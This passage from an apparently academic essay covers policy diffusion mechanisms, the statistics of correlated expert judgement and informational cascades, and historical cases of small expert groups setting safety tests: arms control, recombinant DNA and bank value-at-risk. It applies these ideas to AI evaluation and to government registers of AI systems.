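If organisations adopt a practice because others expect them to, its popularity is weak evidence of how well it works. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, criticises research in this tradition for concentrating on convergence and neglecting cases where institutions become less alike. This criticism also matters for studies of diffusion, because a researcher who collects only similar policies will miss the organisations that considered a practice and rejected it.

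### The standard statistical test

To test for diffusion, researchers usually estimate how an organisation's chance of adopting a practice depends on its own traits and on earlier adoptions by others. For an organisation i that has not yet adopted, the chance that it does so in year t is:

P(yᵢₜ = 1) = Λ(aₜ + b·xᵢₜ + ρ·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·yⱼ,ₜ₋₁)

The terms have the following meanings:

- yᵢₜ is 1 if organisation i adopts in year t and 0 if it does not. An organisation leaves the data after it adopts.
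- Λ is the logistic function, Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- aₜ is a baseline for the year, which allows for events that affect every organisation equally.
- xᵢₜ stands for the organisation's own traits, such as size or wealth, and b for the effect of each.
- yⱼ,ₜ₋₁ is 1 if another organisation, j, had the practice by the end of the previous year.
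- wᵢⱼ is the weight that the researcher gives to j's influence on i, for instance because they are close together or one is larger.
- ρ measures how strongly the chance of adoption rises or falls with the weighted sum of earlier adoptions.

For example, suppose an organisation has four peers and the researcher gives each a weight of 0.25. If two of them adopt, the weighted sum rises from 0 to 0.5. With a ρ of 1.4, the quantity inside Λ rises by 0.7, which roughly doubles the odds of adoption. An organisation with a 10% chance of adopting would then have a chance of about 18%.

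A positive ρ shows that adoption becomes more likely after others have adopted, after accounting for the traits in the model, but not why. The council in the example might have studied its neighbours' results, copied them for prestige, or stopped worrying about losing diners, and ρ would be positive in each case. A national funding condition that applied to some cities before others could also make ρ positive.

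Weights help distinguish between mechanisms only if the mechanisms imply different weights. A larger city nearby could be a source of evidence, a model to copy or a rival, and the same weight could fit all three. Medina, Siciliano and colleagues (2021), in *Network Effects Research*, found a similar problem in studies of public-sector networks, where researchers often use the same network measure for different mechanisms. Of the 223 hypotheses they coded, 40% relied on neither a social theory nor an argument about the structure of the network.

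Researchers can test for learning more directly by adding another weighted sum that counts only the adoptions with good results. An actor that learns should respond more strongly to these adoptions, while one that copies for prestige should respond to who the adopters are. The test requires data on outcomes, which are much harder to collect than adoption dates.

### Learning and emulation in 675 cities

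Shipan and Volden tried to separate the mechanisms by measuring each one and including them all in one model. They studied restrictions on smoking in government buildings, on smoking in restaurants, and on young people's access to cigarettes. Their data cover the years 1975 to 2000 and the 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 residents in 2000. Each city contributed one observation per year for each kind of restriction it had not yet adopted. Cities adopted a restriction in about 1.5% of these observations.

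They measured learning by the share of the state's population living in places that already had the restriction, and emulation by whether the nearest larger city in the same state had it. For competition, they added up the population of adjoining cities and those within ten miles that lacked the restriction, and divided the total by the city's population. They measured coercion by whether the state had its own law and whether it had pre-empted local ones. They also controlled for traits such as income, education, the share of residents in health jobs, and state smoking rates.

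When they tested emulation alone, a city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction if its nearest larger neighbour already had. That estimate fell by more than half when they added the other mechanisms, mainly because of the learning measure, so much of what had looked like emulation was associated with adoption across the state. In the combined model, a larger neighbour's adoption raised a city's odds of adopting by about 58%, and a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of the state's population under the restriction raised them by about 38%.

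They then measured the others' adoptions two years earlier than in the first version of the model. Emulation should be short-lived, so its estimate should shrink more than those for learning and competition:

| Mechanism | Original estimate | Estimate with two-year lag | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 3.20 | 2.47 | 23% |
| Emulation | 0.456 | 0.243 | 47% |
| Competition | −0.0320 | −0.0249 | 22% |

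The reductions can be compared across rows, but the sizes of the estimates cannot, because the measures have different scales. The estimated effect of emulation fell by nearly half and was statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

City size also mattered. A larger neighbour's adoption raised the odds of adoption by 59% for a city of 50,000 but only 34% for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. The effect of learning increased with city size. Each additional percentage point of the state's population under a restriction raised the odds by 3.2% in the smaller city and 4.7% in the larger one. Shipan and Volden suggest that larger governments are more capable of learning from others. They found no clear difference in how well large and small cities resisted coercion, although they had expected large cities to resist it better. In a separate model, pre-emption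 cut the odds of a local law by 94%.

The study gives good evidence that more than one process was involved, because the measures showed different patterns over time and across cities. Its evidence that one of these processes was learning is weaker. The learning measure counts people living under a restriction and, like the regulator's eight adoptions, includes no information about outcomes. Shipan and Volden call it a measure of the opportunity to learn. They defend it by pointing out that cities rarely repealed these laws and that public health research had found such restrictions effective. Councils in a state with many restrictions therefore had access to favourable evidence, but the data do not show that they used it. They might also have been following a lasting change in what people in the state considered normal.

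Records of debate can help with this problem. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of how people described smoking restrictions in American states, found that some descriptions could be predicted from how common the policy was in a state's diffusion network. Earlier adoptions may therefore affect the arguments about a policy before anyone votes on it. If those arguments refer to results elsewhere, they are more direct evidence of learning than a sequence of adoption dates.

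### Common causes

Organisations can also adopt the same practice at about the same time without influencing one another. If a national report drew attention to the dangers of second-hand smoke, many councils might respond to this common shock by restricting smoking within a few years. A shared problem can have the same effect more slowly, because organisations with similar needs may independently find similar solutions.

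The yearly baseline in the adoption model removes the effect of a shock only if the shock affects everyone equally. Suppose a health campaign leads neighbouring cities in one region to adopt together. A model with weights based on distance would wrongly attribute this to diffusion. Similar traits cause the same problem, because organisations that resemble one another are often in contact too. Controlling for wealth or education helps, but researchers can control only for measured traits.

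Public registers of the AI systems that governments use are a recent case. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares the fields in different registers, using a common list of 23. The score for each pair of registers is the number of fields that both have divided by the number that at least one has, so it ranges from 0 for no shared fields to 1 for identical fields.

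If designers borrow from recent examples, registers launched at about the same time might be more alike. The 82 pairs launched within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for the 38 pairs launched further apart. When Das and Guha repeatedly shuffled the launch dates among the registers, a difference at least this large arose by chance about 18% of the time (p = 0.184). They conclude that the data provide no evidence that registers launched close together are more alike.

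Even a clear difference would not have established borrowing. Every register had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation, but a useful register probably needs both. Das and Guha note that similar administrative problems, widely circulating norms and a limited vocabulary for describing AI systems could produce similar fields. Likewise, the shared name of the virus-shell tests at Anthropic and OpenAI does not by itself establish borrowing.

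The result does not rule out diffusion either. Governments may have borrowed the idea of a register and designed the fields to suit their own administrations. They may also have borrowed from a much older register, which a comparison of launch dates would miss. To identify a mechanism, Das and Guha want evidence of relationships between adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, participation in the same professional network, or a record of the design decisions.

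### Observable signs

More than one mechanism can operate in the same case. A large city may learn from early results, a smaller one may copy it, and the state may then require the policy everywhere else. The signs below are therefore most useful when researchers apply them to each adoption separately and check them against documents and interviews.

| Explanation | What the adopter responds to | Signs to look for | Evidence against it |
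|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Results of earlier adoptions | Adoption follows the release of results; successful versions spread further; the adopter cites outcomes | The adopter acted before any results existed, or ignored known failures |
| Emulation | The identity of earlier adopters | Quick adoption after a respected peer; an effect that soon fades; copied details that do not fit | The adopter responds equally to successful adopters of low standing |
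| Competition | Rivals' choices and their costs or benefits | Adoption or delay follows rivals' moves; internal documents discuss lost customers or investment | The adopter has no rivals affected by the practice |
| Coercion | A law, a funding condition or a threat | Adoptions cluster around a deadline and stop at a jurisdiction's border; wording matches the rule | Adoption came before anyone proposed the requirement |
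| Common cause, without diffusion | A shared event or problem | Organisations with no contact adopt at the same time; similarities are limited to what the task requires | Shared errors or arbitrary details, or a record of direct borrowing |

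## What changes when there are few experts

The cities that restricted smoking could draw on public health research and on the experience of many other cities. Organisations that adopt a method in a new technical field have less to draw on, because the field has few experts. That shortage can mean that few people can do the work, that there are few independent sources of evidence because the experts rely on the same data or on each other, or that there is no settled way to tell who is an expert.

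These problems often occur together, but they don't have to. A large profession can depend on a single dataset, and a field can have plenty of qualified people without good evidence that the qualifications reflect expertise. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) mentions mental health professionals as an example of the second case. They had many credentials, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that their expertise was very much in doubt.

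### Few people

Suppose twelve people can judge whether a certain kind of test is sound. Five of them wrote one such test and four work for organisations that already use it, which leaves three outsiders to review it. Those three also have to review every other test of that kind. Some methods will probably go into use without outside review, even if all twelve are excellent.

Organisations in a small field also share advisers. If a company and a ministry adopt a method on the same specialist's advice, their two decisions depend on one person's judgement. A ministry that doubts the advice may have nobody else to ask. This adds to the advantage Haas expects experts to have when governments first regulate an issue.

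A small number of experts is not in itself a reason to distrust them. If experts answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority vote of three experts is wrong about 22% of the time and that of five about 16%, compared with 30% for one expert. This improvement depends on the experts making different mistakes.

### Few independent sources

Experts tend to make the same mistakes if they trained together, use the same data or share an untested assumption. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

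The simplest case shows how much smaller that number can be. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is:

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

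Ten experts with r = 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

As the number of experts (n) grows, the effective number of independent experts approaches 1/r, so with a correlation (r) of 0.5, even a very large group is equivalent to at most two independent experts. A field that trains ninety more people in the methods of its first ten can do more work, but the average of its experts' judgements hardly becomes more accurate. Adding a few people who use different data or methods would improve it more.

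Correlated errors also bring experts' estimates closer together, which makes the experts look more reliable than they are to a minister who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy. With r = 0.5, the expected variance of the estimates around their own average is half what it would be for independent experts.

The formula assumes that all experts are equally accurate and all correlations are the same. r is hard to estimate without past questions that the experts answered and whose answers are now known, and a new field has few of these. An organisation can still ask its advisers where they trained, what data they used and whether they had seen each other's conclusions.

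### How copying hides evidence

Organisations can also lose independent evidence by watching each other. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed mathematically how this can happen even if everyone reasons correctly.

In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. It is worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and costs ½. Each person receives a private signal about its value that is right with probability p. They can see all earlier decisions, but not the signals behind them. Anyone who finds adopting and not adopting equally attractive tosses a coin.

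Suppose that the decision-makers are organisations considering a new test method, that p is 0.7, and that the method is in fact worth adopting. The sequence then develops as follows:

1. The first organisation has only its own signal, so it adopts if the signal is favourable and rejects if it is not. Its decision reveals its signal.
2. The second organisation does the same as the first if its own signal agrees. If its signal disagrees, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin.
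3. If the first two organisations both adopted, the third adopts whatever its own signal. The first adoption reveals a favourable signal, and the second came from either a favourable signal or a coin toss. Together they outweigh one unfavourable signal. Even with such a signal, the third organisation puts the chance that the method is good at (1 + p)/3, or 57%.
4. The fourth organisation knows that the third would have adopted in any case, so it learns nothing from the third decision. It is in the same position as the third and also adopts, as does everyone after it.

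The same reasoning leads everyone to reject the method if the first two organisations reject it. If the first two make opposite choices, their signals cancel out and the third organisation starts again from the beginning. The probabilities after two decisions are:

- both adopt, which is the right choice: p(p + 1)/2 = 0.595
- they make opposite choices: p(1 − p) = 0.21
- both reject, which is the wrong choice: (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 = 0.195

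Opposite choices restart the process with the same odds, so the share of sequences that eventually settle on the wrong choice is 0.195/(1 − 0.21), or about 25%. The general formula is:

(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

The result is the same if the method is worthless and adopting it is the mistake. 79% of sequences settle within two decisions and 96% within four. The number of later adopters does not affect the error rate, because their decisions contain no new information.

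| Accuracy of each signal | One organisation alone is wrong | A sequence settles on the wrong choice | A majority of 11 independent signals is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | less than 0.1% |

If each organisation's own assessment is right 70% of the time, a cascade of a thousand organisations is only slightly more reliable than a single organisation's assessment. A majority of three independent assessments would be more reliable than either.

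A respected expert who acts first can make matters worse. Suppose the first organisation's signal is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and they all know this. The second organisation defers to the first, so later organisations learn nothing from its decision and follow too. They are then all wrong 29% of the time. If the first organisation is right only 69% of the time, the second trusts its own signal when the two conflict, which gives later organisations more to learn from. Only about 20% of sequences then settle on the wrong choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that, in general, everyone after the second person is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the others. They expect the best-informed person to go first in practice, because that person loses least by not waiting for others. They think this pattern applies when a veteran works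 among novices, as is likely in a young field.

### What breaks a cascade

The derivation assumes that private signals are independent, that everyone knows the order of decisions, that nobody gains or suffers by conforming, and that people have only two choices. In a footnote, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right action when people can choose from a continuous range. Finer choices reveal more of the evidence behind them. For instance, others learn more when an organisation adopts a test for one narrow purpose than when it simply says yes to the test.

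Organisations can also publish their evidence. If everyone could see the evidence behind earlier decisions as well as the decisions themselves, a long enough run of contrary evidence would change what people did. When a developer publishes its results along with its choice of test, others can check why it chose that test instead of guessing.

A cascade depends on so little evidence that a public signal can end it, even one weaker than a single organisation's private signal. In a numerical example with 75% accuracy, the probability that the right cascade is under way by the thousandth person is 0.81 without public information. It rises to 0.86 with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 0.98 with ten. A late arrival with unusually good information can also break a cascade, because it has more reason than its predecessors to trust its own signal.

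Weak public information released before anyone has decided can discourage people from acting on what they privately know, and some of those who decide later may be worse off. Once a cascade has started, people's decisions no longer reveal what they know, so new public information can only help.

One of the paper's possible examples is a New Mexico village with 84 maize growers. A new hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. It fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided the hybrid tasted worse. The reversal is consistent with a broken cascade, but also with growers learning from their own harvests. Either way, adoption in 1947 was a poor guide to whether the seed suited the village.

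### Choosing whom to believe

The organisations in the cascade model know how accurate each signal is, but a real minister or manager usually has to work out who is reliable. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem, in which a novice with no confident opinion on the subject must decide which of two apparent experts to trust when they disagree. The novice could try to settle the question directly, but philosophers have found this unpromising because, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains, the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Goldman therefore lists five sources of evidence about the experts themselves.

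The experts' arguments are one source of evidence. A novice may be unable to check technical claims but can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman regards this as an uncertain sign of expertise, since skilled debaters can give the same impression. Novices can still use it in a new field if somebody is willing to argue the other side in public, which is less likely when the only people who could do so are colleagues.

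A novice can also count how many other experts agree. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to explain when this helps. If X and Y both endorse a claim H, the novice should multiply the odds of H by:

[P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not H)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)]

Suppose claim H starts at even odds and expert X is right 70% of the time. X's endorsement raises the probability of H to 70%. If expert Y is equally accurate and independent, Y's endorsement raises it to 84%. But if Y repeats X's opinion 80% of the time whether or not H is true, Y's endorsement is equally likely in both cases, and the probability stays at 70%. Y adds evidence only if Y would have caught some of X's mistakes, for instance by doing a separate experiment or checking X's reasons.

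Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason for caution about the principle is that a follower who chose carefully whom to follow provides some evidence that the leader is reliable. But the novice can use that evidence only if they know how the follower chose. In a field where most people learned from the same few teachers, many may never have made such a choice.

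Goldman's third source, credentials and ratings from other experts, depends on established authorities. A new field has none, or has only the people whose expertise is in question. Qualifications from older fields are a partial substitute. A doctorate in virology is good evidence that someone understands viruses, but weak evidence that they can design a test of a language model.

Evidence of interests and biases is easier to obtain, since a novice can find out who pays an expert without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This kind of evidence remains useful in a new field unless nearly all the experts have the same employers or funders, which leaves the novice with no unbiased expert for comparison.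 Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract money.

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence for deciding whom to trust. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the specialist was right. A novice can trust someone who has often made such predictions correctly without understanding the method behind them. Experts in a new field have had little time to build such a record. They can build one fairly quickly for short-term questions, such as how a system will score on a task next year. Warnings of rare disasters are harder to check. If a government acts on a warning and no disaster follows, nobody can easily tell whether the warning was correct.

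Having few experts most weakens the two sources of evidence that involve other experts' opinions: agreement and credentials. A novice in a new field is therefore likely to judge experts by their arguments, their interests and a short record of minor predictions.

### Control without a settled profession

If no profession controls a subject, people from several professions can claim it. In *Epistemic Arbitrage*, Seabrooke (2014) examines professionals who work across national borders and exploit opportunities between bodies of knowledge. They create a market for their own services by offering policy solutions that combine different kinds of knowledge. The successful ones become "arbiters" of which knowledge and practices count. Managers have reasons to encourage them, because doing so gives managers more influence over which knowledge is dominant and more control over their staff.

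Seabrooke expects more of this in "thin" transnational environments than in "thick" domestic ones, where established professions defend their territory. Henriksen and Seabrooke add that struggles between professionals often matter more than which organisation has the formal mandate for an issue. Issue professionals, as they call them, gain control by working through professional and organisational networks at the same time.

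A new technical field may have few experts even within one country. For example, a specialist who explains language models to biologists and biology to engineers may have no audience that can check the whole argument, because the biologists can judge only the part about biology and the engineers only the part about language models. The specialist may well be the right person to ask, since the problem requires both kinds of knowledge. But a less competent person who was equally persuasive would have much the same influence in that position.

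### When only some organisations can evaluate

Organisations could avoid many of these problems by testing a method before they adopt it, but few may have the staff to do so. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) uses a computer simulation to examine what happens when only some organisations can evaluate what they copy.

The simulation has 100 firms, each with a set of choices that affect one another, so a practice that helps one firm may harm another. Each firm first makes every improvement it can find by itself. It then copies part of what a successful neighbour does, or takes a practice from a catalogue of combinations that recur among the ten best firms. A blind adopter takes whatever practice it is offered, while an informed adopter compares several candidates (five in the main version) and adopts the best one only if it improves on what the firm already has.

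The catalogue was useful only to firms that could evaluate it. Informed use of the catalogue was the best strategy in 51 of 69 settings, and blind use was never the single best. Good judgement mattered more than a long list of candidates, since the benefit levelled off at about eight candidates even on hard problems. Informed firms obtained about half the possible gain when their judgements had a correlation of 0.5 with the true value of a practice, and almost none when the correlation was zero.

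Almirall and Tucci then varied the share of firms that could evaluate. In six settings, the smallest share that improved the best solution found anywhere in the population ranged from 5% to 50%, and in four of them it was 10% or 25%. A minority of capable firms can therefore be enough to raise the population's performance. As the share of capable firms rose, the average improved because those firms did better. The firms that could not evaluate did no better, and some did slightly worse.

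The simulation also supports a point from the Beta example, in which unpublished failures misled a regulator. The catalogue's compilers could identify useful practices only by comparing firms with and without each practice, including unsuccessful firms. The best firms performed too similarly for the compilers to tell which of their shared practices had helped. The compilers also needed variety, because they would have had nothing to compare if every firm had converged on the same set of practices.

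Almirall and Tucci state that their model does not represent the AI industry. In its main version, evaluation costs nothing, and firms can judge a practice's future value more directly than most real organisations can. The finding that blind adopters don't benefit also depends on the simulation's assumptions that whether a practice helps depends on the firm, and that firms don't share what their evaluations found. But if a safety test has a flaw that affects everyone, one organisation that finds and publishes the flaw can help others that could never have found it themselves.

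### More influence, less reliability

If these arguments are right, a shortage of experts can increase their influence while making the methods that spread on their advice less reliable. Officials with nobody else to consult are more likely to follow the advice they get, and close agreement among experts makes that advice more convincing, even when the experts are not independent of one another. There are also fewer people who can catch a mistake before others copy it.

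To test this, researchers could measure influence by the share of experts' recommendations that organisations adopt unchanged, and reliability by the share of adopted methods that later pass an independent check. Every method would need an equally thorough check, rather than just a count of known errors, because a field with few experts may also find fewer of its errors. They should also compare methods of similar age and difficulty, since people make more mistakes on new problems however many of them are working on it.

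Relieving each of the three kinds of scarcity should have a different effect. Training more people in the existing methods should shorten delays but do little to make the methods more reliable. Adding people with separate data, or publishing more results, should improve reliability even if the number of experts stays the same. Better records of past predictions should shift influence towards the people whose predictions were right. The prediction would be wrong if methods from small, closely connected groups passed independent checks as often as methods from larger and more varied ones.

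The main objection is that a small group may coordinate and correct itself faster. A dozen people who know one another can discuss a problem within days, while a large profession might need years of conferences and journal articles. A small group can also share evidence before anyone acts. If eleven organisations pooled independent signals that were each 70% accurate, they would be wrong 8% of the time, compared with 25% if they only watched each other's decisions. Goldman accepts that a small group can deserve more trust than a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

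The objection is strongest when members have different evidence and share it. If they share only conclusions, they can start a cascade among themselves, and if they all have the same data, pooling it adds little. Haas observed that members' ties discourage them from recanting, which suggests that a close group may be slow to correct an error it has publicly defended. Researchers could compare small and large groups by how long they take to change a method after a flaw is first reported, and by how many flaws outsiders find that members had missed.

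## Earlier fields where small expert groups set the tests

Experts can correct a mistake only if they have evidence of it. Nuclear strategists, molecular biologists and bank risk managers each devised a way to judge a danger, which governments adopted while the field was still young. The strategists had no nuclear war to study, while the biologists could run cheap laboratory experiments. The banks had new trading results every day, but those results contained little information about rare, very large losses.

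### Nuclear arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to limit their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the idea to an American epistemic community. The study appeared in the same special issue as Haas's ozone case.

The idea was unusual because it treated defence as dangerous. The argument runs roughly as follows:

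1. Each side deters the other by being able to strike back after an attack.
2. If an attack could destroy one side's weapons on the ground, its leaders may fire first in a crisis to avoid losing them.
3. A missile defence around one side's cities has a similar effect, because it could stop the few enemy missiles that survived an attack.
4. Both sides are therefore safer if their weapons are hard to destroy and their cities are undefended.

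Most senior American officers thought such theories "odd", according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. The theories came from economists such as Thomas Schelling, from Albert Wohlstetter's studies of vulnerable bombers and missiles at the RAND Corporation, and from scientists who had worked in wartime laboratories. Adler describes the community as several factions with common ground against their rivals, so an influential community may need less cohesion than Cross proposes.

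Members of the arms control community reached the American government through advisory posts and publications. Jerome Wiesner directed the staff of a government study of nuclear defence, which convinced him that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. He then joined the President's Science Advisory Committee. The journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control in 1960, and an enlarged edition sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies. The government later based its negotiating position on the community's ideas.

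The ideas reached Soviet experts mainly through unofficial meetings. The Dartmouth group, which brought Americans and Soviets together, held its first conference in 1959. In 1964, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a meeting in India of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss nuclear weapons. Another group, named after the American scientist Paul Doty, met for ten years from 1965.

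Soviet views changed over this period. RAND researchers noted in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners seemed uninterested in the technical approach to arms control. A flurry of Soviet articles in 1964 and 1965 discussed a change of military doctrine, although the Soviet Union also paraded what appeared to be a missile defence system in November 1964. The timing is consistent with persuasion, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have changed minds on both sides without any contact between experts.

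State interests are a rival explanation, and Adler himself lists several that gave Soviet leaders reason to sign the treaty. They thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, wanted to secure parity with the United States, and hoped to save money for the civilian economy. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that the treaty's supporters pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at once. A government could therefore sign it for advantage without accepting the strategists' theory.

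These interests explain why Soviet leaders wanted an agreement, but they explain less well why it restricted defences, which most governments normally want. Still, a government that expected to lose a race in missile defence had reason to restrict it. Records of what Soviet leaders said to each other would be better evidence of their reasons than the treaty's terms. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that American thinking had changed partly because technology forced it to and partly because people had spent a decade discussing the subject.

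Engineers could test whether a radar or an interceptor worked, but no test could show directly whether the theory was right that undefended cities made war less likely. No nuclear war followed the treaty, as the theory predicted, but luck or fear of nuclear weapons would explain that equally well. Schelling described the expectation that nobody would use nuclear weapons as "somewhat self confirming". If both governments act on a theory, their behaviour may fit it even if the theory was wrong to begin with.

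Without a test, people had little to judge by except arguments and the number of experts on each side. The strategist Herman Kahn complained that about 90% of the scientists who usually spoke in public or advised the government part-time on defence opposed missile defence. If most of these scientists relied on the same models, their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

### Recombinant DNA

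Recombinant DNA is a technique, first reported in 1972, for moving genes from one species to another. In a typical experiment, researchers insert a piece of foreign DNA into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. Scientists feared that such a bacterium might escape from the laboratory and cause disease.

The scientists who raised concerns about recombinant DNA research worked in the field themselves. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes how a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in 1974 asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments. The letter also called for an international conference and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee.

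About 150 people from 15 countries attended the conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California. It lasted from 24 to 27 February 1975, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The participants agreed that most research should continue and that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. They divided experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and advised against a few, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* presents these categories as provisional. Protection was to be strictest at first, and later evidence could move a type of experiment to a higher or lower risk category.

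The NIH's advisory committee held its first meeting the day after the conference ended, and the NIH issued guidelines in 1976. They set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The standard of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Inward air flow throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets in which scientists work through glove ports |

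The guidelines added three levels of biological containment, which relied on organisms that survive poorly outside a laboratory. EK1 required K-12, a harmless strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, and approved carriers for the foreign DNA. For EK2 and EK3, researchers weakened the strain further, for instance by making it need nutrients that are scarce in nature. They also had to give the NIH data on how well it survived, so that others could check the claim that it was safe.

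The method spread mostly through funding. Institutions had to follow the guidelines to receive NIH money, and other federal agencies adopted them too. By the end of 1977, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on the subject, but none reached a full vote. Private companies therefore complied voluntarily unless a state or city had its own law.

In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a review board studied it. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended that the research continue under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The lay board's agreement gives the guidelines some support, although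 its members had to rely on other people for the technical facts.

The NIH later relaxed the rules. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a cause of disease. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some of the least hazardous. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who was then the NIH's director, recalls the revision as a "long struggle". The new guidelines included a procedure for changing them, which the NIH then used about every three months. In January 1980 it lowered physical containment for some experiments with K-12, which researchers used in about 80% of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

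The NIH proposed its formal programme for assessing the risks in April 1979, four months after the largest relaxation of the rules. The decision to relax them therefore depended more on expert consensus and early experience than on the experiments the programme then organised. Later evidence supported the decision. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Containment may have prevented accidents, so this record does not show that the first rules were unnecessary. The years after 1978 are more informative, because researchers worked with less containment and still found no harm.

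Critics of Asilomar argue that the scientists defined the problem too narrowly, and the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's broader implications as still controversial. The summary statement partly supports the criticism. It covers accidental harm to laboratory workers, the public, animals and plants, but not deliberate misuse as a weapon, the ethics of altering human genes, or ownership of the results. It also warns that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture could cause serious problems, though it offers few proposals for dealing with them.

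The guidelines improved so quickly partly because the question was narrow and therefore easier to answer. Researchers could test bacterial survival and find that a containment level was too strict, but they could not use laboratory results to establish that the conference should have discussed weapons.

The participants were also not the best-qualified people to answer every part of the question they chose. They acknowledged that molecular biologists do not usually study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and recommended working with specialists in infection and microbial ecology. The NIH's advisory committee likewise started with 14 members, all scientists. At its own request, it gained two outsiders in 1976, a professor of government and a bioethicist. The 1978 revision expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes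 or the environment.

### Bank market risk

Market risk is the risk that a bank loses money because prices move. Banks commonly measure it by value-at-risk (VaR), the loss they expect not to exceed over a given period at a given confidence level. If a bank has a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million, it expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred.

The experts in this case were the banks' own risk managers and modellers. In 1994 J.P. Morgan published RiskMetrics, its method for calculating value at risk, which other banks could use or adapt. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for the capital that banks must hold against losses, had proposed its own method in April 1993, but the industry criticised that method as inflexible. The committee then revised the proposal to let banks use their internal models, according to FX Markets'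 *Basle Committee Revises Market-Risk Proposals Allowing Use Of Banks' Risk-Measurement Models*.

The committee adopted the final amendment in January 1996. US regulators went beyond permitting banks to use their own VaR models and required it of banks with significant market risk, under a rule in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996). A method that banks had developed for themselves became a legal requirement for some of them within about two years of RiskMetrics.

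Regulators also took backtesting from the banks, as a way to check models they had not built. In backtesting, a bank compares each day's VaR with the profit or loss that followed. A loss larger than the VaR is an exception. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) requires banks to count the exceptions over the latest 250 trading days. An accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average (1% of 250).

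Chance alone can produce more, so the committee defined three zones:

- Green is zero to four exceptions and has no consequence.
- Yellow is five to nine. The regulator normally raises the bank's capital requirement unless the bank can show that its model is sound.
- Red is ten or more. The regulator assumes that the model is faulty and raises the requirement automatically.

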